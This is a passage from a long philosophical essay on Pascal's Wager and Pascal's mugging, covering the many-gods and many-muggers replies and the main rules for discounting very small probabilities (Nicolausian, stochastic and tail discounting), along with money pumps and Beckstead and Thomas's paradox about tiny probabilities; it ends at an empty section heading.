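According to the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager, Pascal's table leaves out too many possibilities. It has one column for the Catholic God and one for no God, but the second should be split among all the other gods there might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot, who said that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". Mackie suggested that the church that saves people might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Cargile showed that anyone can invent endless gods, since for every number x there might be a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else.

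Pascal's defenders reply that these gods are not equally probable. Schlesinger would bet on the most probable god when several bets have infinite expected rewards. Jordan would dismiss gods that have no tradition behind them, and Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals. Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers that these Parisians also knew of Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism.

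Diderot's imam helps an atheist less than he seems to, because he offers a reward for a different belief. Someone who found both his argument and Pascal's convincing would still have a reason to wager on one god or the other. Only a possible god who rewards unbelief could cancel the case for believing at all. Yudkowsky mentions one, "Professor God", who lets only atheists into Heaven. Similarly, Pascal needs a second mugger who would reward him for keeping his wallet, not one who also wants it.

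### A stranger in the alley

Hiller and Hasan give Pascal a reply. As he reaches for his wallet, a Mysterious Stranger asks how anyone can be sure that the mugger's friends are working with him. Suppose Pascal turns down 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and one of the friends then gives him the same number because he turned them down. The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal says he thought people were reluctant to give zero probability to anything possible. The Stranger then asks the mugger for a lower bound on the chance that something wonderful will happen to Pascal if he refuses, and the mugger has no answer.

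Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response. A person told of a tiny chance of a vast reward may discount it if the opposite choice offers equally large and equally likely rewards that nobody has mentioned. The mugger tricked Pascal by drawing attention to the far-fetched outcomes on only one side. Before that, Pascal was ignoring those on both sides, which did him no harm.

The test here is whether the chances balance, however small they are. Pascal admits that when he drives to work, his exhaust fumes have a slight chance of making the world worse. They are less likely to make it better, so he should count the harm. The mugger then tries to turn the rule against him. He might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these has a minute probability, so perhaps Pascal should ignore them all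 and stay where he is. But moving away makes every one of these blows less likely and no matching set of blows more likely, so Pascal steps back.

### How exact the balance has to be

The mugger protests that he has at least given his word. Pascal suggests that all stories that break the laws of nature have about the same minimal chance of being true. This can't be right, because some of these stories combine others and must be less probable. The Stranger proposes instead that each unlikely outcome of paying is matched by an outcome of refusing with the same probability and reward. He concedes that if the two sets of outcomes differed in total value, perhaps Pascal should accept the offer.

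This is a large concession. Let a be the chance that Pascal gets the happy days if he pays, and b the chance that he gets them if he refuses. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so paying has the better expected value whenever

(a − b) × days promised > 1

If a is 10⁻¹⁶ and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, Pascal is justified in keeping his wallet only if b is at least 99% of a. If the mugger promises 10³⁰ days, b can't fall short of a by more than one part in 100 trillion. Nobody can compare the probabilities of two fantastic stories that precisely, and the mugger can always make the required match closer by promising more days.

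Yudkowsky saw this problem when he introduced the mugging. He thought rival gods dealt easily with the original Wager, because it is easy to argue that infinite payoffs cancel, but that with finite stakes any small difference between the probabilities dominates the calculation. A reader replied that refusing to pay was no more likely to kill people than to save them. He said that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause endless suffering in some world outside ours, and he typed it anyway. Someone answered that the mugger had said he would kill them, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third reader doubted that this applied to the mugger. If he really has powers from outside the world, he may not behave as ordinary people do, and if he doesn't, he began the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit.

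It isn't clear whether these considerations favour paying or refusing. Hiller and Hasan think the demand for money counts against the mugger, which may favour refusing, but that result would be awkward too. If b is 1% larger than a and the prize is 10³⁰ days, refusing is worth a trillion happy days more than paying. Pascal should then give up almost anything to keep the wallet from the mugger, though his real reason for refusing is that he wants to keep his money.

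When the stakes are limited, opposing dangers can cancel even if they match much less closely. The precaution discussed earlier has a burden equivalent to 1,000 lives and saves an expected 8,000 by removing a one-in-a-million danger to 8 billion people. If it also creates a 0.9-in-a-million chance of an equally deadly catastrophe, the net saving is only 800 lives, and it is no longer worth its burden. The same is true whenever the chance it creates is within about 12% of the chance it removes. Nobody can change that by naming a bigger number, because there are only 8 billion people to kill. Cancelling therefore works better in ordinary disputes than against the mugger, for whom Hiller and Hasan devised it.

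### Why this story and not another?

The Stranger has to invent a rival because the mugger has already chosen which story they will discuss. Yudkowsky and Nesov, in *Privileging The Hypothesis*, describe this as the fallacy of singling out a hypothesis without enough evidence to justify the attention. Their example is a murder in a town of a million people, with no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective admits that nothing points to anyone in particular, then suggests considering whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass did it.

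If the murderer lives in the town, Snodgrass has a one-in-a-million chance of being guilty, like everyone else. To raise that to even one in ten, the police would need evidence more than 100,000 times more likely if he did it than if he didn't, and the detective has none. But once his colleagues start discussing where Snodgrass was that night, they are treating him as a suspect before anyone has given a reason to. The mugger does the same thing to Pascal by singling out a being that wants 10 livres, when countless beings might secretly control Pascal's fate and might want countless other things from him.

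This complaint is unfair if somebody had evidence for the hypothesis before proposing it. Physicists considered the danger of black holes at the collider because some theories with extra dimensions implied that the machine could make them. That wasn't enough to show that the danger was serious, but it was a reason to examine black holes rather than a catastrophe picked at random.

The complaint also doesn't apply to precautions that work whichever story is true. The people of the town can lock their doors without knowing who the murderer is, whereas arresting Snodgrass helps only if he did it. Similarly, a store of emergency food is useful after a volcanic eruption, a war or a crop disease. Its supporters have to show that some such disaster is likely enough to justify the expense, but not that one is much more likely than the others.

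### A reputation for paying

Yudkowsky wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". One of his readers turned this into a reason to refuse, arguing that if he let very unlikely threats control his decisions, anyone could manipulate him by inventing a threat with big enough numbers, and others would learn that this worked.

The money Pascal could lose to future muggers isn't reason enough to refuse this one. Even if he paid every mugger he ever met, he could lose only what he owns, and a threat to 3^^^^3 people outweighs that even at a very small probability. The further threats that paying would encourage are a better reason to refuse. If Pascal has a reputation for paying, more people will threaten 3^^^^3 lives to get his money, and one of them might be able to carry out the threat. The stakes are then equally vast on both sides. Someone who makes threats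 for profit also has little reason to threaten a person who never pays, so a firm policy of refusing may prevent threats altogether, even if giving in would sometimes be better once a threat has been made.

The policy works only if the mugger knows about it and cares. It doesn't deter someone who would carry out his threat for fun, or who can't tell in advance how his victim will respond. It also fits threats better than promises. In Bostrom's dialogue the mugger offers a reward, and if he were honest, Pascal would be glad to meet more people like him. The danger of a reputation for generosity is that it would attract swindlers.

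None of this applies to natural hazards. A government's policy of never paying for asteroid defence has no effect on an asteroid's course. The people who warn about asteroids might respond to incentives, though. If a government paid for protection against every catastrophe anyone described, people would soon describe many more. That is a good reason to demand evidence for each claim, but not to ignore an asteroid once astronomers have found it and calculated its orbit.

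### Two pounds and two shops

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who makes no claim to magic. He tells a modern descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to produce a plague that will end humanity. He says the vaccine plant attached to the brewery is two pounds short on its electricity bill, and that buying one more pint would cover it. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million. The probability that the whole story is true is therefore one in a quadrillion.

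If a billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, ten quadrillion people are yet to be born. The pint would therefore save an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway, which reduces the figure to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, this is still about 2,000 days for two pounds. The mugger mistakenly says 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint.

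The mugger then tells Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, because everything he does carries some risk of destroying humanity. Suppose he is choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes an important diplomatic building. Driving there slightly raises the chance that he will crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty against nuclear war. Pascal replies that the same shop uses calming pale blue packaging, while the other uses a bright orange that makes people slightly more likely to lash out. If he helps the first shop stay in business, some future leader may shop there and avoid a rash decision. Pascal concludes that the risks balance out, so he can go to whichever shop he likes.

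The mugger admires the story but isn't persuaded. Two opposing stories need not be equally likely, and even the smallest difference in probability is enough reason to prefer one shop to the other.

The mugger is right that the risks are probably not exactly equal, but Pascal can act on the difference only if he has some idea which shop is riskier. Suppose the choice changes the probability of extinction by 10⁻²⁰. If ten quadrillion lives are at stake, that change is worth two days of one person's life, so Pascal should go to the safer shop if he knows which it is. If he has no idea, the expected difference is zero. If he is 50.0001% confident that the blue shop is riskier, avoiding it is worth about a third of a second, and a shorter queue would matter more. The mugger can't increase this value much, because the number of future people is based on an estimate about the Earth and he can't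 make up a larger one.

The pint is similar. Pascal has only the mugger's word that the brewery makes vaccines, and a thirsty stranger would say that whether or not it was true. For all Pascal knows, the brewery makes the plague instead. If he gave the two pounds to a real vaccine laboratory, his gift would still be very unlikely to prevent an epidemic. But an equal chance of causing one wouldn't cancel that small chance of doing good, because he has good evidence that vaccines prevent far more epidemics than they cause. He would then have to decide whether the chance was worth two pounds. Hiller and Hasan say their argument answers Balfour only where the risks are symmetrical, and they think at least some of Balfour's are.

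### Must a fanatic pay?

Suppose the two sides don't quite cancel, and the probabilities slightly favour paying the mugger. Someone who accepts fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better, would then seem bound to hand over her wallet. Kaczmarek's unpublished paper *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* argues that she can accept fanaticism without being bound to pay.

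He compares two offers. A shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension, while the warlord will release her medicine if it snows in Los Angeles. He stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, but he would still accept only the warlord's.

Kaczmarek's explanation is that an outcome can be improbable without being far-fetched. The chance of a coin landing heads ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand, but nobody who saw it happen would have to revise their beliefs about coins. If the man's spell worked, she would have to throw out her best understanding of the world. So he first suggests that she may ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to that understanding.

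That rule fails when she is unsure how the world works. Suppose she has built a device that will destroy the Earth if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory of gravity is true, and she thinks the two theories equally likely. The end of the world is outlandish on one theory but not on the other. Averaging the two might make it outlandish enough to ignore, yet she would be wrong to switch the device on. Kaczmarek therefore revises the rule so that an outcome is outlandish if she gives only a tiny total credence to the models of the world that allow it. Snow in Los Angeles is consistent with the models she believes, but rescue by magic is not, so she may treat paying the man as a guaranteed loss of her change.

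This gives her a reason to disregard small differences between far-fetched outcomes, which the many-muggers reply lacked. She doesn't have to find a rival for each mugger. But under the rule she still ignores possibilities because they are improbable. The cut-off applies to whole models of the world instead of single events, and Kaczmarek does not say where it should be. If physicists had given extra dimensions one chance in a thousand and called them outlandish, the rule would have given them no reason to check whether white dwarfs survive the black holes that a collider might make.

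Kaczmarek makes ignoring outlandish outcomes optional, because magic is still a genuine possibility and he is inclined to let people take a chance on it. He points out that this can permit irrational choices. Suppose someone can choose between two equally unlikely magical bets, one of which pays twice as much as the other. If she may ignore the larger prize and count the smaller one, she may choose the worse bet. Requiring her to ignore both would solve this, but then she could never gamble on magic.

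He also expects that a mugger with an ordinary story will eventually have to resort to fantasy, because one person can realistically do only so much. But Balfour's mugger reached ten expected lives with a story about a brewery and an unpaid electricity bill. A fanatic can't dismiss that story as outlandish, so she has to ask whether buying the pint is any more likely to save humanity than not buying it.

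### Turning the argument round

We can test any argument from a tiny chance by replacing the proposed action with its opposite while keeping the same kind of evidence and the same stakes. If the reversed argument is just as good, neither version gives anyone a reason to act.

Mazzocchi argued that recombinant DNA research should be banned if there was the smallest possibility that it would create a killer bacterium. His argument fails this test. Someone could reply that a killer bacterium might arise in nature and the research might produce the only cure, so a ban is unacceptable if there is the smallest possibility of that. Both arguments rely only on what could happen. A critic of the research could have broken the tie with evidence about a particular experiment, such as evidence that it would put the gene for a dangerous toxin into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

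An opposite story defeats a warning only if it has equally good support, since anyone with some imagination can invent one, as Pascal did with the coloured packaging. When an engineer says that a dam needs repairs, someone can reply that the repairs might bring it down. But engineers have records of what happens to dams with and without repairs, and if those records show that repaired dams fail less often, the reply is much weaker than the warning. The town then knows that the repair would help, but not yet how much. If it would only reduce the chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000, the town might save more lives by spending the money on moving people out of the valley.

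## May very small probabilities be ignored?

Suppose Pascal grants that the mugger's story is possible, that one in 10 quadrillion is a fair estimate of its chance, and that no opposite story cancels it. He can still say that a chance that small isn't worth bothering about. This is a reply to premise 5, the rule of maximising expected value, because he ignores a chance he admits exists.

The general form of this reply is small-probability discounting, the rule that probabilities below some threshold count as zero in decisions. The rule is about three hundred years old and began with a puzzle about gambling.

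### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, described the puzzle in a letter of 1713. In the version that later writers use, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 dollars if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Her expected winnings are

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum grows without limit. If she goes by expected money, she should give everything she owns for a single game, although she has only a 1 in 16 chance of winning more than 20 dollars. She would also value the game more highly than any prize it could pay her, since every prize is finite. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, remarks that this seems irrational.

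Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. On his formula, a millionaire should pay about 21 dollars to play. But the organiser can get round this limit by making the prizes grow faster, or by offering something that doesn't lose its value as people get more of it, which is why Bostrom's mugger offers happy days.

Nicolaus had already suggested a different approach in 1714, when he wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they add a great deal to the expectation. If the player ignores long runs of tails, only a few of the 1s in the sum are left, and the game is worth a modest amount however fast the prizes for those runs grow.

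### Where to draw the line

Bernoulli did not say how small a probability had to be to be ignored. The French naturalist Buffon based his answer on the risks that sensible people already ignore. According to the mortality tables of his day, a 56-year-old man had about 1 chance in 10,189 of dying within 24 hours, and such men do not worry about dying within a day. Buffon concluded that people could ignore anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. With that threshold, only the first 13 tosses of the St Petersburg game count, and the game is worth about 13 dollars.

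Condorcet, a mathematician and contemporary of Buffon's, chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying in a day and a 37-year-old's.

Buffon's evidence is weaker than it looks. The man who ignores the chance of dying today has about a 3.5% chance of dying within the year, and he may well have made a will because of it. He ignores today's risk because there is little he can usefully do about it today, so ignoring it doesn't show that he treats it as zero.

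Nicholas Smith is one of two philosophers who have revived the idea in this century. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), he defended it as a solution to the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which the player wins money if the first head comes on an odd toss and loses money if it comes on an even one. The expected value is the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., but adding the terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no definite expected value. With Buffon's threshold, only the first 13 terms remain, and they add up to about 0.73 in any order.

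Smith thinks that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. He also allows that the threshold for ignoring them may vary between situations, and that it might not apply to a gamble with finitely many outcomes. The mugger's offer has finitely many outcomes, so his view may not help Pascal.

Bradley Monton, who coined the name "Nicolausian discounting" in 2019, goes further and thinks that rationality requires people to ignore very small probabilities. He lets each person choose a threshold. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row, which makes the St Petersburg game worth about 50 dollars. Pascal's figure for the mugger is below this threshold, but only by a factor of five. Monton admits that he does not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory", and much of the work since then has been about why such a theory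 is so hard to formulate.

### Splitting a danger into pieces

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exploding this year and killing everyone in the town beside it. Under Buffon's threshold, the town should take this risk seriously. But the explosion could start in any of ten valves, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing it. If the town considers the valves one at a time, it can ignore all ten, even though the total risk is still 1 in 5,000.

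A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post that defends a version of discounting, gave a more extreme case in which an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time will ignore each risk and keep eating badly, although she is more likely than not to get at least one of them.

The obvious repair is to lump together outcomes that are equally good or bad. The ten scenarios are equally bad whichever valve explodes, so they count as one outcome with a probability of 1 in 5,000. Kosonen considers this the least arbitrary way of counting outcomes. But it fails when the outcomes differ slightly. If an explosion at the first valve would kill 1,001 people, one at the second 1,002, and so on up to 1,010, there are again ten different outcomes, each too unlikely to count.

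Excluding any outcome because it is unlikely also creates a problem. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who do this become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. A manager who ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance of an explosion sees no benefit in reducing it to 1 in 2 million, even if the work is free.

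She could use the ignored possibilities to break ties, and then she would do the free work. But she still wouldn't do it if it cost a penny, since then there is no tie to break. Kosonen shows that tie-breaking can also go wrong in a stranger way. Take a threshold of 3%, which is far too high but keeps the numbers simple, and two gambles that depend on the same random event:

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
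|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and may turn out better. But in each gamble the chance of $100 is below 3%, so the discounter ignores it and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A then has an expected value of 0.50 / 0.99 × $10, or $5.05, while B has 0.49 / 0.98 × $10, or $5.00. She chooses A because B's extra chance of $100, which she ignores, replaces a chance of $10 that she would have counted.

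A better repair is to apply the threshold to the probability of doing *at least* as well or as badly as a given outcome, rather than to the probability of that exact outcome. Kosonen calls one version of this stochastic discounting. The discounter finds the most extreme outcome that passes the threshold and treats anything more extreme as if it were that outcome. Both gambles have a 51% chance of paying at least $10, so both are worth $5.10, and the tie goes to B because it has a better chance of paying $100.

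At the chemical plant, the chance of at least 1,006 deaths is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the chance of at least 1,007 is lower. The town therefore counts the four worst explosions as killing 1,006 people each. The expected loss is still about 0.2009 lives, compared with 0.2011 if the town ignored nothing, so splitting the danger more finely makes almost no difference.

### The same small risk every day

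A cyclist saves a few minutes a day by riding to work on a road where she has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of a fatal accident. She ignores this risk each morning because it is a tenth of Buffon's threshold. If she rides every day for ten years, her chance of being killed is about 3.6%. She would never have accepted that risk for the time saved if she had considered the ten years together.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that small probabilities cannot rationally be neglected. Part of his argument, according to Kosonen, is that neglecting them causes trouble when people make a series of choices. Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. On their view, the cyclist should consider whether to use that road regularly, and should then take the 3.6% into account.

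*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay, applies the same fix to seatbelts. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill had observed that people who wear seatbelts act on very small probabilities and that nobody calls them fanatics. The essay answers that the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a driver who puts on her seatbelt is following a policy that reduces a substantial risk. Her behaviour is therefore no precedent for making large sacrifices over one-in-a-million chances.

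*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to turn this into a principle. People who go by expected value can usually expect to do well in the long run because their wins and losses average out, but some chances are too small for this to happen within a lifetime. If someone took a gamble with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success every second for 60 years, she would make about 1.9 billion attempts and still almost certainly never win. The post therefore suggests ignoring a probability if a person would expect it to come up less than once in a lifetime of such gambles. It immediately acknowledges that this threshold is too high, because most people will never have a fatal crash and the rule would therefore imply that they don't need seatbelts.

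The harder question is which choices to group together. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year is far below Buffon's threshold for this year, but over two centuries the chance adds up to about 1 in 5,000, which is above it. The nature of the danger doesn't settle whether a government should think in years or in centuries. A commenter on the post suggested adding up the risks of car crashes, fires and everything else that might happen to a person, but then asked how to group risks with different probabilities.

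Grouping one person's choices doesn't prevent collective losses, either. Another commenter proposed an "inverse lottery" with 10,000 tickets, in which one ticket holder, chosen at random, pays 20,000 dollars and everyone else receives a dollar. Anyone whose threshold is a little above 1 in 10,000 will ignore the risk of losing and take a ticket, and she may do so only once in her life. If all the tickets are taken, the organiser pays out 9,999 dollars and collects 20,000. The players could avoid this by considering what happens if they all take tickets. But if everyone has to add up everyone else's choices as well as her own, very few probabilities will be small enough to ignore.

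This repair does work against the mugger. If Pascal met one every second for 60 years, his chance of ever meeting an honest one would still be about 1 in 5 million, so he can refuse them all as a matter of policy.

### On either side of the threshold

Suppose the precaution with a burden equivalent to 1,000 lives would remove all danger of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. If the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 9,999, the precaution saves about 800,000 lives in expectation. If it is 1 in 10,001, a follower of Buffon counts the benefit as zero, even though nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe precisely enough to tell these two probabilities apart.

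Making the threshold gradual doesn't help when the stakes are enormous, as one commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* realised. He had thought of counting a danger fully if it would come up at least once in a lifetime, ignoring it if it would come up less than a hundredth as often, and giving it partial weight in between. But even a small partial weight makes an enormous danger outweigh everything else, so the cutoff just moves from dangers that strike once in 80 years to dangers that strike once in 8,000.

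Tail discounting, a relative of stochastic discounting, does better. The discounter ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and judges the option by the expected value of the rest. If the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 9,999, nearly all of that probability falls in the discarded slice. The remainder is about 1 in 100 million, or 80 expected lives, which is too few to justify the burden of the precaution. As the probability of catastrophe rises, the number of expected lives increases without a sudden jump, and the precaution becomes worthwhile at about 1 in 9,988.

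The drawback is that she underestimates every extreme danger, including those well above the threshold. She treats a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing 8 billion people as if it were about 1 in 10,000, which leaves about 800,000 expected lives out of her calculation.

None of this helps anyone decide where the threshold should be. Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of about 200 billion. Monton thinks there is no right answer and each person may choose. Kosonen finds that reasonable for someone's private gambles but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is really better. A town deciding about a chemical plant can't use a different threshold for each resident, which may be one reason some regulators set their own cut-offs.

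It is hard to find a threshold that is both safe and useful in disputes about catastrophe. Under Buffon's threshold, people would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 billion lives, although removing that risk would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Monton's threshold avoids that mistake because it almost never applies. At odds of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the expected loss from the death of everyone on Earth is a few millionths of a life, and nobody would take a burdensome precaution to prevent that. His threshold matters only when someone claims that far more than 8 billion lives are at stake, and even then it may be too low. Balfour's Pascal gave the story about the pint and the vaccine one chance in a quadrillion of being true, which is just above Monton's threshold.

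### Paying to keep a bad gamble

Stochastic and tail discounting avoid the worst of these problems, but Kosonen argues that someone who uses either can be led through a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave her worse off.

Suppose, again for simplicity, that the threshold is 2%, and a woman who uses stochastic discounting holds a ticket. It has a 98% chance of paying her a dollar and a 2% chance of leading to a coin toss, in which she either wins a dollar or loses a million. Altogether she has a 99% chance of winning a dollar and a 1% chance of losing a million. Since 1% is below her threshold, she ignores the loss and values the ticket at 99 cents.

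If it comes to the coin toss, someone will offer to cancel it for free. She knows she would accept, because by then the chance of losing a million would be 50%, and she couldn't ignore that. So keeping the ticket as it is gives her a 98% chance of a dollar and a 2% chance of nothing, which she values at 98 cents.

Before any of this happens, a trader offers to make the coin toss binding for half a cent. She would then be back to a 99% chance of a dollar, less the fee, and she values that at about 98.5 cents, so she pays. She could have had the same gamble for free by turning down both offers, so she is half a cent poorer whatever happens. She has also given up her chance of escaping a coin toss that might ruin her.

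She could avoid the pump by making a plan and sticking to it, a policy known as resolute choice. She would refuse the trader, keep the ticket, and also refuse to cancel the coin toss if it arose. This would save her half a cent, but in the unlucky case she would accept a 50% chance of losing a million dollars when she could have avoided it. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends that, and the loss could be made as large as one likes. Smith and Monton's advice to judge similar choices together doesn't help, because there is only one ticket.

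I think the half cent matters less than what the woman is willing to do to herself. She would gladly make the coin toss binding even if nobody charged her for it. A discounter might answer that this is just what ignoring a 1% chance amounts to, and that calling it irrational assumes what Kosonen wants to prove. That answer is fair but not very comforting. Kosonen acknowledges, however, that people who follow expected value without any limit on utility are also vulnerable to money pumps, so this objection doesn't show that they are any better off than discounters.

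### When every outcome is unlikely

In some gambles every outcome is improbable. If a lottery has a million tickets and each wins a slightly different prize worth about 1,000 dollars, every prize has a one-in-a-million chance, but it would be absurd to value a ticket at nothing. A discounter needs a way to count these prizes while ignoring the mugger's. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise way of doing this either brings back the fanatical choices that discounting was supposed to prevent or leads to circular preferences.

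Kosonen gives an example of such a circle. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and otherwise $1. The discounter compares two options at a time, grouping numbers only when each option pays the same amount for all of them. The discounter then ignores any group whose combined chance is below a threshold of 2%.

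- A beats B, because the numbers 1 and 2 together have a 2% chance, which counts, and A is worth $20 in expectation.
- B beats C, because C's $1,000 has only a 1% chance, and without it C pays $1.
- C beats A, because the two options differ on number 2 but not on number 1. She therefore considers the two numbers separately and ignores both, and on all the others C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she will pay a little for each improvement, someone can sell her the same three options again and again.

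Tail discounting doesn't produce this circle, but according to a published summary of Cibinel's article, it doesn't escape the dilemma. Kosonen describes how it can lead back to fanaticism. Suppose Pascal gives himself a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to heaven, which would be better than any number of happy days the mugger has mentioned. The top slice he cuts off then contains only part of his chance of heaven. The mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days rank below heaven, so he counts them, and their expected value to him is about 100 days. His belief about heaven, which has nothing to do with the mugger, therefore leads him to pay.

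He can avoid this by comparing each option with doing nothing and discounting the gains and losses it would bring. Paying the mugger then gives him only a tiny chance of a vast gain, which he can ignore whatever he believes about heaven. Kosonen shows that this repair will sometimes make him prefer one option to another that gives him at least as good a chance of reaching every level of benefit and a better chance of reaching some.

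Applying the threshold to the difference a choice makes also has an awkward consequence for catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, and each of a million people could reduce that chance by one in 100 million by giving up an evening. Together they would halve the danger. But each person's difference is far below Buffon's threshold, so each can ignore it and stay at home. They can avoid this result by considering their combined effect, but then they must again decide which choices belong in the same group.

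Cibinel also considers letting the threshold vary with the context, as Nicholas Smith does. According to the summary, this fails too, with the same two results.

### Ignoring what would need explaining

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replaces the probability threshold with a test of abnormality. ("De minimis" is a legal term for matters too trivial to consider.) He lets people ignore possibilities that would be abnormal, meaning that, given the evidence, they would need much more explanation than their absence. In the lottery, a win by any particular ticket needs no special explanation, however many tickets there are, so no prize is ignored.

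Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that people could then ignore dangers with very severe consequences. Their example is radon, a radioactive gas that building materials usually give off only in minute amounts. Smith replies that an average is not enough to make a high reading abnormal, since some materials will naturally be above it. If inspectors had tested these particular materials and found them safe, a high reading would need explaining, and a builder could reasonably ignore the possibility. Smith accepts that people may sometimes ignore even extreme dangers. His example is Balfour's trip to the shops, where a collision with an envoy's car might lead to nuclear war. He thinks a shopper who took this into account could end up at a more distant and expensive shop for no good reason.

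Smith suggests using the ignored possibilities to break ties, which avoids choosing an option that is never better and sometimes worse. But if a precaution costs even a penny, the options are no longer tied, as with the manager and the chemical plant. His approach also may not settle Bernoulli's original puzzle. A fair coin can land tails 50 times in a row without anything odd having happened, so it isn't clear that the run would need more explanation than any other sequence of 50 tosses.

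Smith's answer about radon makes sense when the test is reliable and the worst outcome is some harm to the people in one building. A safety report on a particle collider also gives an all-clear, and a disaster afterwards would need explaining. But as Ord and colleagues showed, almost all of the remaining danger comes from the chance that the report is wrong. A physicist who ignored a possible disaster because it would need explaining would therefore ignore nearly the whole risk.

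## Can any consistent rule resist tiny chances?

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that anyone who refuses to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something bigger must accept some other consequence that is also hard to believe. This is a reason to doubt that a better version of small-probability discounting would solve its problems.

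### Fifty thousand good trades

God tells a dying woman that there is no afterlife but gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades. Each one multiplies the number of years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
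|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

She and the devil finish trading within an hour, and she almost certainly dies that night. Each trade looked good because it multiplied her expected years of life by 9.99. Yet hardly anyone would say the last ticket is better than the first.

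Whatever the exact numbers, if a large enough prize can always make up for a small enough cut in its probability, the devil can lead her from certainty down to any chance above zero. She has three ways to respond. She can accept that the last ticket really is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same view as fanaticism. She can refuse one of the trades however much the devil adds to the prize, which they call timidity. Or she can say that every ticket is better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first. Philosophers call this non-transitivity.

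The same ladder works for losses. It starts with a certain year of suffering, and each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of suffering them by 0.999. If each trade makes things worse, then after enough trades, a 2 in 10²² chance of a vast amount of suffering is worse than the certain year. Someone who accepts this would endure the year to remove the tiny chance, as the nonzero-chance argument implies they should.

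### Better at every step and worse at the end

If she accepts non-transitivity, the woman can keep believing both that each trade is good and that the whole series is a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response, and they leave its defence mainly to the philosopher Larry Temkin. But they think a reader could fairly become more confident in it, because their paper raises new problems only for the other two responses.

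It doesn't help her choose, though. Suppose the devil lays all 50,001 tickets on a table and lets her take one. Whichever she picks, she thinks another is better, because each ticket is worse than the next and the last is worse than the first. Like the discounter with circular preferences, she would also keep paying for tickets she had already held. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) adds that the most compelling arguments against transitivity depend on there being several kinds of value. The ladder contains only one, years of happy life.

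### Taking every trade

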